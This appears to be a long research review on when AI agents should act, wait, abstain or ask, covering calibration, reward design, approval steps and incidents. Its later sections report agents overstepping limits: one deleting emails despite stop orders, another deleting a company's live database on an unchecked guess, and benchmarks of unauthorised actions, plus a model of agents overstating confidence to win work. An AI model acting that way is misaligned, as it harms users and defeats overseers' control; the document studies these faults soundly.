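Four of the seven agents had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for stronger models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in response to the evidence without an added prompt. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgements, so they compared a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result onwards. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18.

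Sonnet still often waited too long. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of 100 questions with a permanently broken tool. Without the rule, Sonnet ran out of actions on 29 of those 65. The rule raised its success rate with a broken tool from 40% to 51%, but its average over all six versions rose by only 2 points, which could be chance with so few questions. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, so these results may understate what it can do.

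Extended reasoning made Qwen3-32B answer much more readily. With a permanently broken tool, it answered 97% of questions, up from 11% without extended reasoning. But when the tool recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of questions before getting any real result, up from 2%. Its average success over four versions of the test still rose from 46% to 54%, though the test did not penalize wrong guesses.

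The failures in the main test were also unusually easy to spot. When the tool returned paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the needed facts, the open models called them useless less reliably, between 76% and 97% of the time. After judging five results useless, they answered somewhat more often, on 5% to 21% of questions. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for tools that fail naturally, for example by returning outdated pages.

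### Forecasts that are too low

An agent can also find good evidence and then state too little confidence in its conclusion. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes cases from a test by FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents. In the test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 forecast events in late 2025 using only web pages saved before the events happened.

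One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. Because 1.34 million is barely above the threshold, the agent's calculation supported a chance only somewhat above 50%. Doubts about the ratio should have moved the forecast towards 50%, not well below it.

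In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited a precedent, but put the chance of adoption at 8%. The council adopted one by that route. The agent also noted that escalation between the United States and Venezuela creates pressure for talks, but gave a 10% chance that either country would confirm direct contact. The two presidents later spoke. Schwarz's remaining example is a different kind of error, a forecast that was too high. The agent gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%.

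These examples are highly selected, as the post's title indicates. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed only 130 of the 1,417 forecasts, choosing those with the worst scores and those that trailed a stronger forecasting system by the most. They found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130, and retreating from a good forecast to a more conservative one was only one of several kinds of error.

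Reviewing only the worst-scoring forecasts makes low probabilities look worse than they are. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 events an 8% chance each, about eight will happen, and those eight will get the worst scores. Liptay and colleagues partly guarded against this by rerunning the agent and keeping only errors that it repeated. The cases show that the fault exists, but not that it is common. The agents' calibration curves sagged overall, which suggests that events happened less often than the agents predicted. Forecasts that were too low were therefore probably not the general problem.

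Schwarz suggests that training models not to sound overconfident may have made them reluctant to state justified conclusions, but he didn't test this. The agent in his cases also had to give a forecast either way, so they involve stated probabilities rather than waiting. But an agent that needed 50% confidence before acting would have held back on the New York question, even though its own calculation supported acting.

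### How a general push towards caution can do harm

As in Eleusis, telling an agent to be more careful may reduce early guesses but make needless waits longer. Qwen2.5-7B guessed too early and waited too long in the same test, so making it more or less ready to answer would not correct both faults.

Waiting is especially wasteful when no more evidence is coming. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had to be 90% sure before answering, it would rarely reach that level with a broken search tool, and it would give up the 40% of answers it could get right from memory. At 40% accuracy, guessing breaks even when a wrong answer loses two thirds of a point. If the penalty is larger, Haiku should still stop searching, but say that it doesn't know. The enforced rule didn't offer that choice, so it would do harm where wrong answers are heavily penalized.

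A cautious model can also withhold more right answers than wrong ones. When GPT-4o could abstain in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, it avoided about 229 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but gave up about 337 right ones. Abstaining was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer mattered at least about 1.5 times as much as giving a right one.

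## What makes an agent's guesses better timed?

An agent may guess too early because its evidence is poor, its confidence is inflated, its threshold is wrong, or its actions don't match its beliefs. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one may not fix the others. Developers can rewrite the prompt, correct the agent's confidence using past results, let software decide when to guess, or retrain the model.

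### Announcing a reward for abstaining

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt to change when models answer. The prompt asks for an answer with a confidence figure and states that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also lists five principles, including humility and making no assumptions without evidence.

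The test of the prompt used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Whenever a model abstained, it then had to give its best guess, which showed whether it had held back a right or wrong answer. The last column of the table applies I-CALM's scores to all three prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
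| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 100% | 44% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96% | 68% | −0.34 |
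| Llama 3 8B | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 0.21 |

I-CALM made all three models more selective. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right. But a model that never answered would earn 0.40 points per question, more than any of the three earned with I-CALM. Zong and colleagues regard the very low answer rates under the simpler prompt as impractical, and many users would agree. A reward of 0.4 for abstaining therefore overstates how much those users value an abstention.

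The models also didn't seem to use the scores to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering to over 99%. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers only went from 42% to 43%. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, no answer was worth giving, yet the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right. The announced reward seems to work as a general encouragement to abstain, so a developer would have to find a suitable value by trial.

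Software could have made the same decision by ranking the answers by stated confidence and releasing only the top ones. With the same number of answers released, this method did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini (32% wrong), about the same for Gemini (33%) and worse for Llama (57%). Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved on this method by an average of 28.7% on their measure of how well abstentions target errors. Most of that average comes from a 78% improvement for Llama, while I-CALM did 8% worse than this method for GPT-5 mini.

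### Showing a model its own scores

Inflated confidence needs a different remedy. *Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) adapted a game that teaches people to judge how sure they are. The model answers two-choice questions, states a confidence between 50% and 99%, and gets a score after each one. It also gets a message such as "You are currently overconfident". A summary of its results then goes into the prompt for a separate set of questions.

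On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, this lowered the calibration error (ECE) of all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's calibration error fell from 0.52 to 0.39 in one version of the game. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 70B's calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.09 with no loss of accuracy.

The models probably didn't learn from the scores themselves. In the symmetric version of the game, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 85 points and a wrong one loses 85. At 99%, the gain or loss is 99. A player with an 80% chance of being right would average 41 points by reporting 80% and 59 by reporting 99%, so the scoring rewards exaggeration. The exponential version penalizes confident errors much more heavily, so honest reporting scores best. Yet both versions reduced overconfidence by similar amounts. The models may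 have responded to being told plainly that they were overconfident, or to seeing their average confidence beside their accuracy.

### Correcting confidence from past results

A developer can also correct the agent's confidence after the agent states it, by replacing it with the agent's past accuracy at that confidence level. To do this, the developer needs a record of runs on tasks with known answers, using the same prompt and tools as the real task. From each run, the developer picks one point at which the agent could have committed to an answer, and records the agent's stated confidence and whether its answer at that point was right. The agent's accuracy at each confidence level becomes the corrected confidence for that level, which the harness compares with the threshold.

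The numbers in the next table are invented. A right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, so guessing breaks even when the chance of being right is 67%. The record has 100 answers at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence | Points from 100 guesses | Accuracy on a harder task | Points from 100 guesses there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | −110 | 10% | −170 |
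| 70% | 40% | −80 | 20% | −140 |
| 80% | 50% | −50 | 30% | −110 |
| 90% | 70% | 10 | 45% | −65 |
| 100% | 85% | 55 | 60% | −20 |

An agent that trusts its stated confidence guesses at 70% and above and loses 65 points. With the correction, it guesses only at 90% and above and earns 65 points, but it answers half as many questions and gives up 90 right answers. If the agent can gather more evidence, the harness should compare the corrected confidence with the higher threshold below which waiting is worthwhile, which delays guesses further.

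The correction fails on the harder task. The agent still sometimes states 90% or 100% confidence, and the harness still converts these figures to 70% and 85%. It therefore lets the agent guess and lose 85 points, although abstaining would lose nothing. Because the stated confidence hasn't changed, the harness can't detect the error until someone checks new answers. Fang and colleagues point out more generally that corrections learned from one set of data often assume that later questions will resemble it.

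Even on familiar tasks, 100 answers per level give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate behind the 70% in the table could be below break-even. Isotonic regression reduces this noise somewhat by not letting the corrected figure fall as stated confidence rises.

In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) corrected a search agent's confidence figures with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw token scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. The correction worked on some question sets and failed on others. Afterwards, the agent's calibration error was 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on PopQA, but 0.40 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. On seven of the eight sets, the Brier score was between 0.250 and 0.254, almost exactly the score for reporting 50% every time, so the correction had probably flattened most of the confidence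 figures to about 50%. That is close to the agent's accuracy on PopQA (47%) but far above its accuracy on MuSiQue (11%).

A correction may also stop working during a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* reports that calibration can get worse when a user tries to persuade the model, and proposes calibrating confidence separately at each turn. A record of a model's first answers may therefore be a poor guide to its later ones.

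### When to buzz in a quiz

If a model's confidence doesn't affect when it guesses, correcting the confidence figure won't change the timing. Software outside the model can make the decision instead, as the harness did when it removed a failing search tool.

*Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compared four such controllers in a quiz whose clues arrive one at a time. A player can buzz at any point and must then answer. The simplest controller buzzed once GPT-4o's stated confidence passed a threshold. A second sampled several answers after each clue and added up their agreement until the total reached a limit, much as Wald's test adds up evidence. A third aimed for the highest rate of reward, and the fourth took contradictions into account.

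On 150 questions, the simple threshold averaged 9.84 points, and the elaborate controllers averaged 7.41, 6.87 and 6.32. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.051, compared with 0.142 for the signal based on agreement. GPT-4o's samples often agreed early on a plausible wrong answer, so the controller counted the repeated mistake as evidence.

GPT-4o's confidence was accurate enough to use directly, an exception to the overconfidence found in other tasks. A developer who assumed it was inflated and required higher confidence would have delayed good answers. But the result covers one model and one kind of question. In Eleusis, many models were right about 20% of the time at 80% confidence, so a threshold on uncorrected confidence would cause many early guesses.

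The threshold also has to be high enough. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a quiz competition agent whose developers first tried lower thresholds. The agent buzzed more often, but its expected score fell. It had often identified the right general area without enough clues to choose between similar answers.

### Choosing between a question and a shot

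A controller can do more if it can also work out how useful the next piece of evidence would be. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for a version of the board game Battleship. Ships are hidden on an eight-by-eight grid, and on each turn a player called the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question. A partner called the Spotter sees the whole board and answers. The Captain has up to 40 shots and 15 questions, and tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible.

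The controller keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything revealed so far, each weighted by how likely it is.

1. The language model proposes several questions and translates each into a short program that gives the answer for any board.
2. The controller runs these programs on the sampled boards and picks the question whose answer is closest to an even chance of "yes" or "no", because that answer should remove the most uncertainty.
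3. It finds the square most likely to hold a ship, and the probability of a hit there.
4. For each possible answer to the question, it finds the best square the Captain could then shoot at. It averages the two hit probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is.
5. If 0.95 times this average is higher than the present hit probability, the Captain asks the question. Otherwise it shoots.
6. After an answer, the controller multiplies the weight of boards that agree with it by 0.9 and the weight of the rest by 0.1, because it assumes that the Spotter is wrong one time in ten.

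Suppose the best square has a 50% chance of a hit. The Captain can ask a question whose answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the best square would then have an 80% chance after one answer and a 60% chance after the other. The average is 70%, and 0.95 times that is 66.5%, which is more than 50%, so the Captain should ask. Later in the game, the best square might have an 85% chance, and a question might raise the average only to 88%. Since 0.95 × 88% is 83.6%, which is less than 85%, the Captain should shoot. A question, like any other observation, helps only because the Captain can act differently after each answer.

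Each method played 54 games. The main score, F1, combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and 1 is perfect. With the full controller, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, both above GPT-5's unaided score of 0.72. Llama 4 Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost.

Most of this gain came from better use of the evidence. Better questions alone raised the scores by less than 0.03, because the models still shot badly. Grand and colleagues report a combined gain of 0.30 to 0.37, apparently from better questions and better shots without steps 4 and 5. If so, the timing rule added only another 0.02 or 0.03.

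The weaker models also used up nearly all their questions at the start, a timing fault opposite to guessing early. Human players and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. The timing rule spread the questions through the game. In a second game, *Guess Who?*, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, but that test used the controller's questions and guesses without its timing rule.

The method needs a program that can generate possible states of the world and estimate how likely each one is. This is easy for ships on a grid. To use the same controller for software repair, a developer would have to generate the possible causes of a bug and the result of each test under each cause, which is much harder.

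### Rewarding accurate confidence during training

Training can change the model's confidence itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from that reward. With stated confidence s and outcome z (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the model gets

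z − (s − z)².

A model with probability p of being right gets the highest average reward, p², by reporting p. Being right more often therefore still increases its reward, but very little on hard questions. Raising its accuracy from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward.

The Brier score alone is a bad reward because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports one set of results in which training on the Brier score alone gave a calibration error below 0.01 but an accuracy below 1%, while mixed rewards kept accuracy at 63 to 68%. In a test that recorded abstentions, a small model trained on the Brier score alone abstained about 94% of the time.

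Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested such rewards on agents that search over several turns. Under the reward from Damani and colleagues, a model that reports 0% confidence earns no more for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it loses nothing by being wrong. Xuan and colleagues proposed a reward that keeps a gap between the two. A right answer earns 1 + b(1 − (1 − s)²) and a wrong one loses bs², where s is the stated confidence and b, which can differ between the two cases, sets the importance of calibration. With a single b, a model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. It then earns p + bp² on average, where p is its chance of being right, so it always gains at least as much from better accuracy as it would under the ordinary reward.

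They trained three small models on two question sets and also tested them on SimpleQA Verified, which was not used in training. Each cell gives accuracy on that set, then calibration error.

| Model | Ordinary reward | Brier score subtracted in full | Reward with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35%, 0.61 | 21%, 0.03 | 37%, 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41%, 0.44 | 24%, 0.05 | 41%, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42%, 0.29 | 33%, 0.04 | 42%, 0.11 |

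The better calibration carried over to new questions, and with the gap, accuracy did not fall. The agents also became better at ranking their answers, which a fixed correction can't achieve. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Xuan and colleagues report that calibration also improved when they replaced the offline search tool with live web search. But these were all short factual questions, so the results show transfer to new questions more than to a new kind of task. When the researchers trained a separate agent to solve maths problems with code, its calibration error on one set of competition problems fell only from 0.69 to 0.57.

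It is still unclear which reward works best. Xu and colleagues retested both on Qwen2.5-7B, where the reward from Damani and colleagues preserved accuracy and calibrated the model better than the reward with a gap (average calibration errors of 0.19 and 0.30 over eight question sets). Xu and colleagues' own method, DualStake, reduced the error from 0.52 to 0.18 without lowering accuracy, even though six of the eight sets were not in its training data.

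DualStake asks for the agent's confidence after each search as well as after the answer, which helps with timing because a stopping rule needs a figure before the agent commits. In models without calibration training, confidence after the last search was also better calibrated than confidence after the answer. However, DualStake's reward rises in proportion to stated confidence when the answer is right and falls in proportion when it is wrong, with confidence limited to 10–90%. This has the same flaw as the symmetric scores in the credence game, because a model does best to report 90% whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and 10% otherwise. If training fully succeeded, a harness could not distinguish a 60% answer from a 95% one, since the model would report 90% for both.

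### Predicting whether a long task will succeed

In a longer task, an agent's current step can be reasonable even though the attempt will fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting at every step whether the whole attempt would succeed. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control agent that learned only to write its confidence in the right format.

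The agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Its confidence can therefore help a developer decide which tasks to hand to a person at the outset, but is less useful for deciding when to stop during an attempt. Hathidara also trained agents on recorded runs, where a simple predictor based on the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. An agent's confidence can therefore appear to predict success partly because it reflects how far the run has progressed. Hathidara reports that the improvement carried over to a second text-based environment, though distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task remained difficult.

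Training that only lowers confidence could make some agents worse. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), overconfident failures made up 34% of training runs on single-turn tasks, but only 4 to 5% on a multi-turn assistant task. On the multi-turn task, agents more often succeeded when they had not expected to, in 14 to 35% of runs depending on the training method. Unlike a penalty for confident mistakes, a reward based on the Brier score corrects underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

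Results on unfamiliar tasks are encouraging but incomplete. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though the paper still describes calibration on new kinds of questions as challenging. The tests used single questions, with no evidence for the models to gather.

Improving a model's confidence estimates also doesn't make the model act on them. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a model trained only to report calibrated confidence still answers every question. A developer can add a confidence threshold in the harness or reward abstention directly. Open rubrics would reward it directly, and the small model's training on dice and timers in effect did so. But according to Damani and colleagues, a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them,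 and then it can't learn to solve them or find out how often it would have been right.

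## What does this mean for agents that act in the real world?

In Eleusis, a wrong guess loses two points, and the player learns at once that it was wrong. An agent that deletes a file, sends a payment or changes a patient's record may be unable to undo a mistake. It may learn of the mistake months later or never, too late to be more careful with its next action. The possible losses also vary widely within one task. An agent tidying a shared folder might rename a draft and delete the only copy of a contract, both under the same instruction about how confident to be.

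Suppose that an action gains 1 point if it is right and loses 20 if it is wrong. By the break-even formula, the agent should act only if its chance of being right is above 20/21, or about 95%. The developer therefore adds a confidence gate, a rule in the harness that allows an action only when the agent reports a confidence above that figure. The agent passes the gate every time by reporting 97%, but it is right only 85% of the time. If its reports were accurate, each action would gain 0.37 points on average (0.97 − 0.03 × 20). Instead, each action loses 2.15 points on average (0.85 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.15), so the user would be better off if the agent never acted.

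An error of 12 percentage points is small compared with the overconfidence in the chess variant, but it does so much damage here because one wrong action cancels the gain from 20 right ones. Raising the required confidence to 99% would help only if the agent were right more often when it reported 99%.

### Undo, check or ask

The developer can instead reduce the loss from a wrong action. If the harness keeps deleted files for 30 days, a wrong deletion might lose 1 point, for somebody's time, instead of 20. The same agent then gains an average of 0.70 points per action. At 85% accuracy, it gains points on average whenever a wrong action loses less than about 5.7 points. The developer can therefore set thresholds by reversibility, with a strict threshold only for actions that nobody can undo. The developer has to classify the actions in advance, though, and a backup that the agent can also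 delete doesn't make a deletion reversible.

When an action can't be undone, a quick check beforehand may be enough to make acting worthwhile. Suppose the check takes effort worth 0.1 points, stops nine in ten wrong actions and lets all the right ones through. The agent then carries out a wrong action in only 1.5% of cases, so the average is 0.85 − 0.015 × 20 − 0.1 = 0.45 points. With these numbers, the check is worthwhile if it stops at least three quarters of the wrong actions. It probably won't do that if the agent only rereads its own reasoning, because the same mistake may look right again. Looking up which server holds a file, by contrast, gives the agent new evidence.

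The agent can also ask the user before acting. If a question takes 0.3 points of the user's time and the user always judges correctly, asking about every action earns 0.55 points on average. An agent with accurate confidence could ask more selectively. Acting alone at confidence p brings an average loss of (1 − p) × 20 points from wrong actions, which is less than the 0.3 points for asking only when p is above 98.5%. Between 30% and 98.5% the agent should ask, and below 30% the proposal isn't worth the user's time. If undoing a wrong action cuts the loss to 1 point, the agent can act alone above 70%.

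The table compares these arrangements for the agent that is right 85% of the time. The figures are invented, and different ones would change the ranking.

| Arrangement | Average points per proposed action |
|---|---|
| Confidence gate alone | −2.15 |
| Agent never acts | 0 |
| Automatic check that stops 90% of wrong actions | 0.45 |
| User approves each action and stops every wrong one | 0.55 |
| User approves each action and stops half the wrong ones | −0.95 |
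| Undo that cuts the loss to 1 point | 0.70 |

Asking the user can therefore be the second-best arrangement or worse than doing nothing, depending on how many mistakes the user notices. Under these assumptions, the user has to stop about 82% of the wrong actions for asking to be better than doing nothing.

### How often do coding agents ask?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, across 500,000 sessions. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

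Many of these stops had little to do with doubt about a risky step. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups.

An agent with good timing would ask more often on harder tasks. But longer tasks also give an agent more chances to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To judge the timing, researchers would also need to know how the work turned out when Claude Code went ahead without asking.

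Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That can work if the person has time to notice a mistake and the damage is reversible.

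People who have to approve every step may stop paying attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, writes that many users had been clicking yes mostly without thinking. He welcomes a newer setting, auto mode, that sends only the more dangerous commands to a person. Anthropic's data suggest that this could require little human review. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A harness could send all of those to a person and let the rest proceed. But that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Claude classified each action on its own, without seeing the systems around it.

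### Acting without permission, or without evidence

An agent may be nearly certain that an email is junk and still lack permission to delete it. Acting without permission is a different fault from acting without enough evidence, and public accounts of incidents often fail to distinguish the two.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and the instruction was lost. The agent began clearing out old mail and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like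 She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The accounts differ on the damage. The AI-generated summary in an OECD incident monitor entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Either way, the agent acted without permission. Neither account shows that it misjudged which emails were unimportant, so a confidence gate might have allowed every deletion.

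An incident in April 2026 is a better example of an unchecked assumption. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command to the hosting company, Railway. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a problem with its login details blocked it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent had standing instructions never to guess, but it later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and "didn't verify," according to Tom's Hardware in *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

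The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation of an earlier action is new text that may not describe what led to the action. But the outcome supports the important part. Crane says the agent was trying to repair the test system and destroyed live data, so its assumption about the volume was wrong and no check caught the error. The agent also had no permission to delete anything, so both faults were present. The Verge reports that the data was later recovered.

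Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their permission. They turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks, each with a list of actions that the user had not authorised. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The harness allowed such actions, but every task could be completed without them. Each of four models ran all the tasks in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

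The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. These tasks recreate situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate for ordinary work could be much lower. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents showed little sign of applying a stricter standard to more harmful actions, much as models kept answering questions when the stated penalty rose.

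Agents that asked the user a question before finishing took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked mainly when the limits of their permission were obvious. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy person might not do.

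Requests that leave out the target are closer to premature guessing, because the agent lacks a fact that it could look up or ask for. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for running and maintaining software systems. When agents acted, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs broke at least one limit, because the agent changed the wrong object, changed more than the user intended, or both. Changing the wrong database suggests that the agent didn't check an assumption, while doing extra work on the right one may be a question of what it was permitted to do. According to Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* ("A single sentence changed Claude Code's behaviour"), warnings about the consequences didn't significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear.

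### Limits in the prompt and limits in the harness

A written limit can work well. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code exceeded the request in 17.1% of runs without that text and in none with it. But the developer has to anticipate the limit, and the agent has to keep the instruction in its working memory. Yue's agent lost its instruction, and the PocketOS agent guessed despite an instruction not to.

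A block in the harness doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgement. If OpenClaw had been unable to delete mail until Yue pressed a button, compaction could not have removed the restriction. But a block can stop useful work, and it covers only the routes the developer knows about. At PocketOS, the agent used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions.

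The evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. Playtech reports that in tests by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three other harnesses. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands but found only small differences between harnesses, with average overstepping rates from 18.1% to 19.7%. The tasks and settings differed, so a harness that limits an agent well in one set-up may not do so in another.

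### Will the person who reviews the action notice a mistake?

Requiring a person's approval is a safeguard only if that person sometimes says no or admits to not knowing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this effect. In them, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would usually lead to a mistake.

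The table shows how often people declined. In the first four experiments, those with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In the last, its answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI answers | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, stored AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
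| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI advice gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Participants' average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 76 out of 100 with advice and 30 without.

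When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so guessing broke even on average at 50% confidence. In the third experiment, people without AI answered 27% of questions correctly and declined 41%, an average loss of about half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16% correctly and declined 8%, an average loss of about 6 cents. Payment led people with AI to consult it less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

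These people had reason to trust the advice, since nobody had told them that it was usually wrong, and AI models answer many questions well. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test advice that is usually right, larger sums of money, or professionals who approve an agent's actions. A database engineer who reviews a deletion knows more about databases than these people knew about the films. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an approval step provides an independent judgement. A reviewer who sees "delete this volume, 97% confident" may stop asking whether there is enough information to decide.

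Reviewers might do better if they saw the evidence and recorded their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, though the experiments didn't test this. A developer can directly measure how often reviewers catch bad proposals by adding some deliberately wrong ones to the queue and making sure they can't be carried out even if approved. In the worked example, a reviewer who approved more than about 18% of these wrong proposals would do more harm than good.

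### When a confidence report affects the agent's next job

So far the agent's reports have been wrong because it misjudged its chances. An agent might also know its chances but overstate them, if a high figure wins it more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a game between an agent and a user.

In each round, the user can do a task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee to try it. Suppose success is worth 10 points to her, doing the task herself takes 4 points of effort, and the fee is 1 point. She nets 6 points by doing the task herself and an average of 10p − 1 by delegating, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate if p is above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low and reports one or the other. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know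 how honest or able the agent is, and she sees the result only if she delegates.

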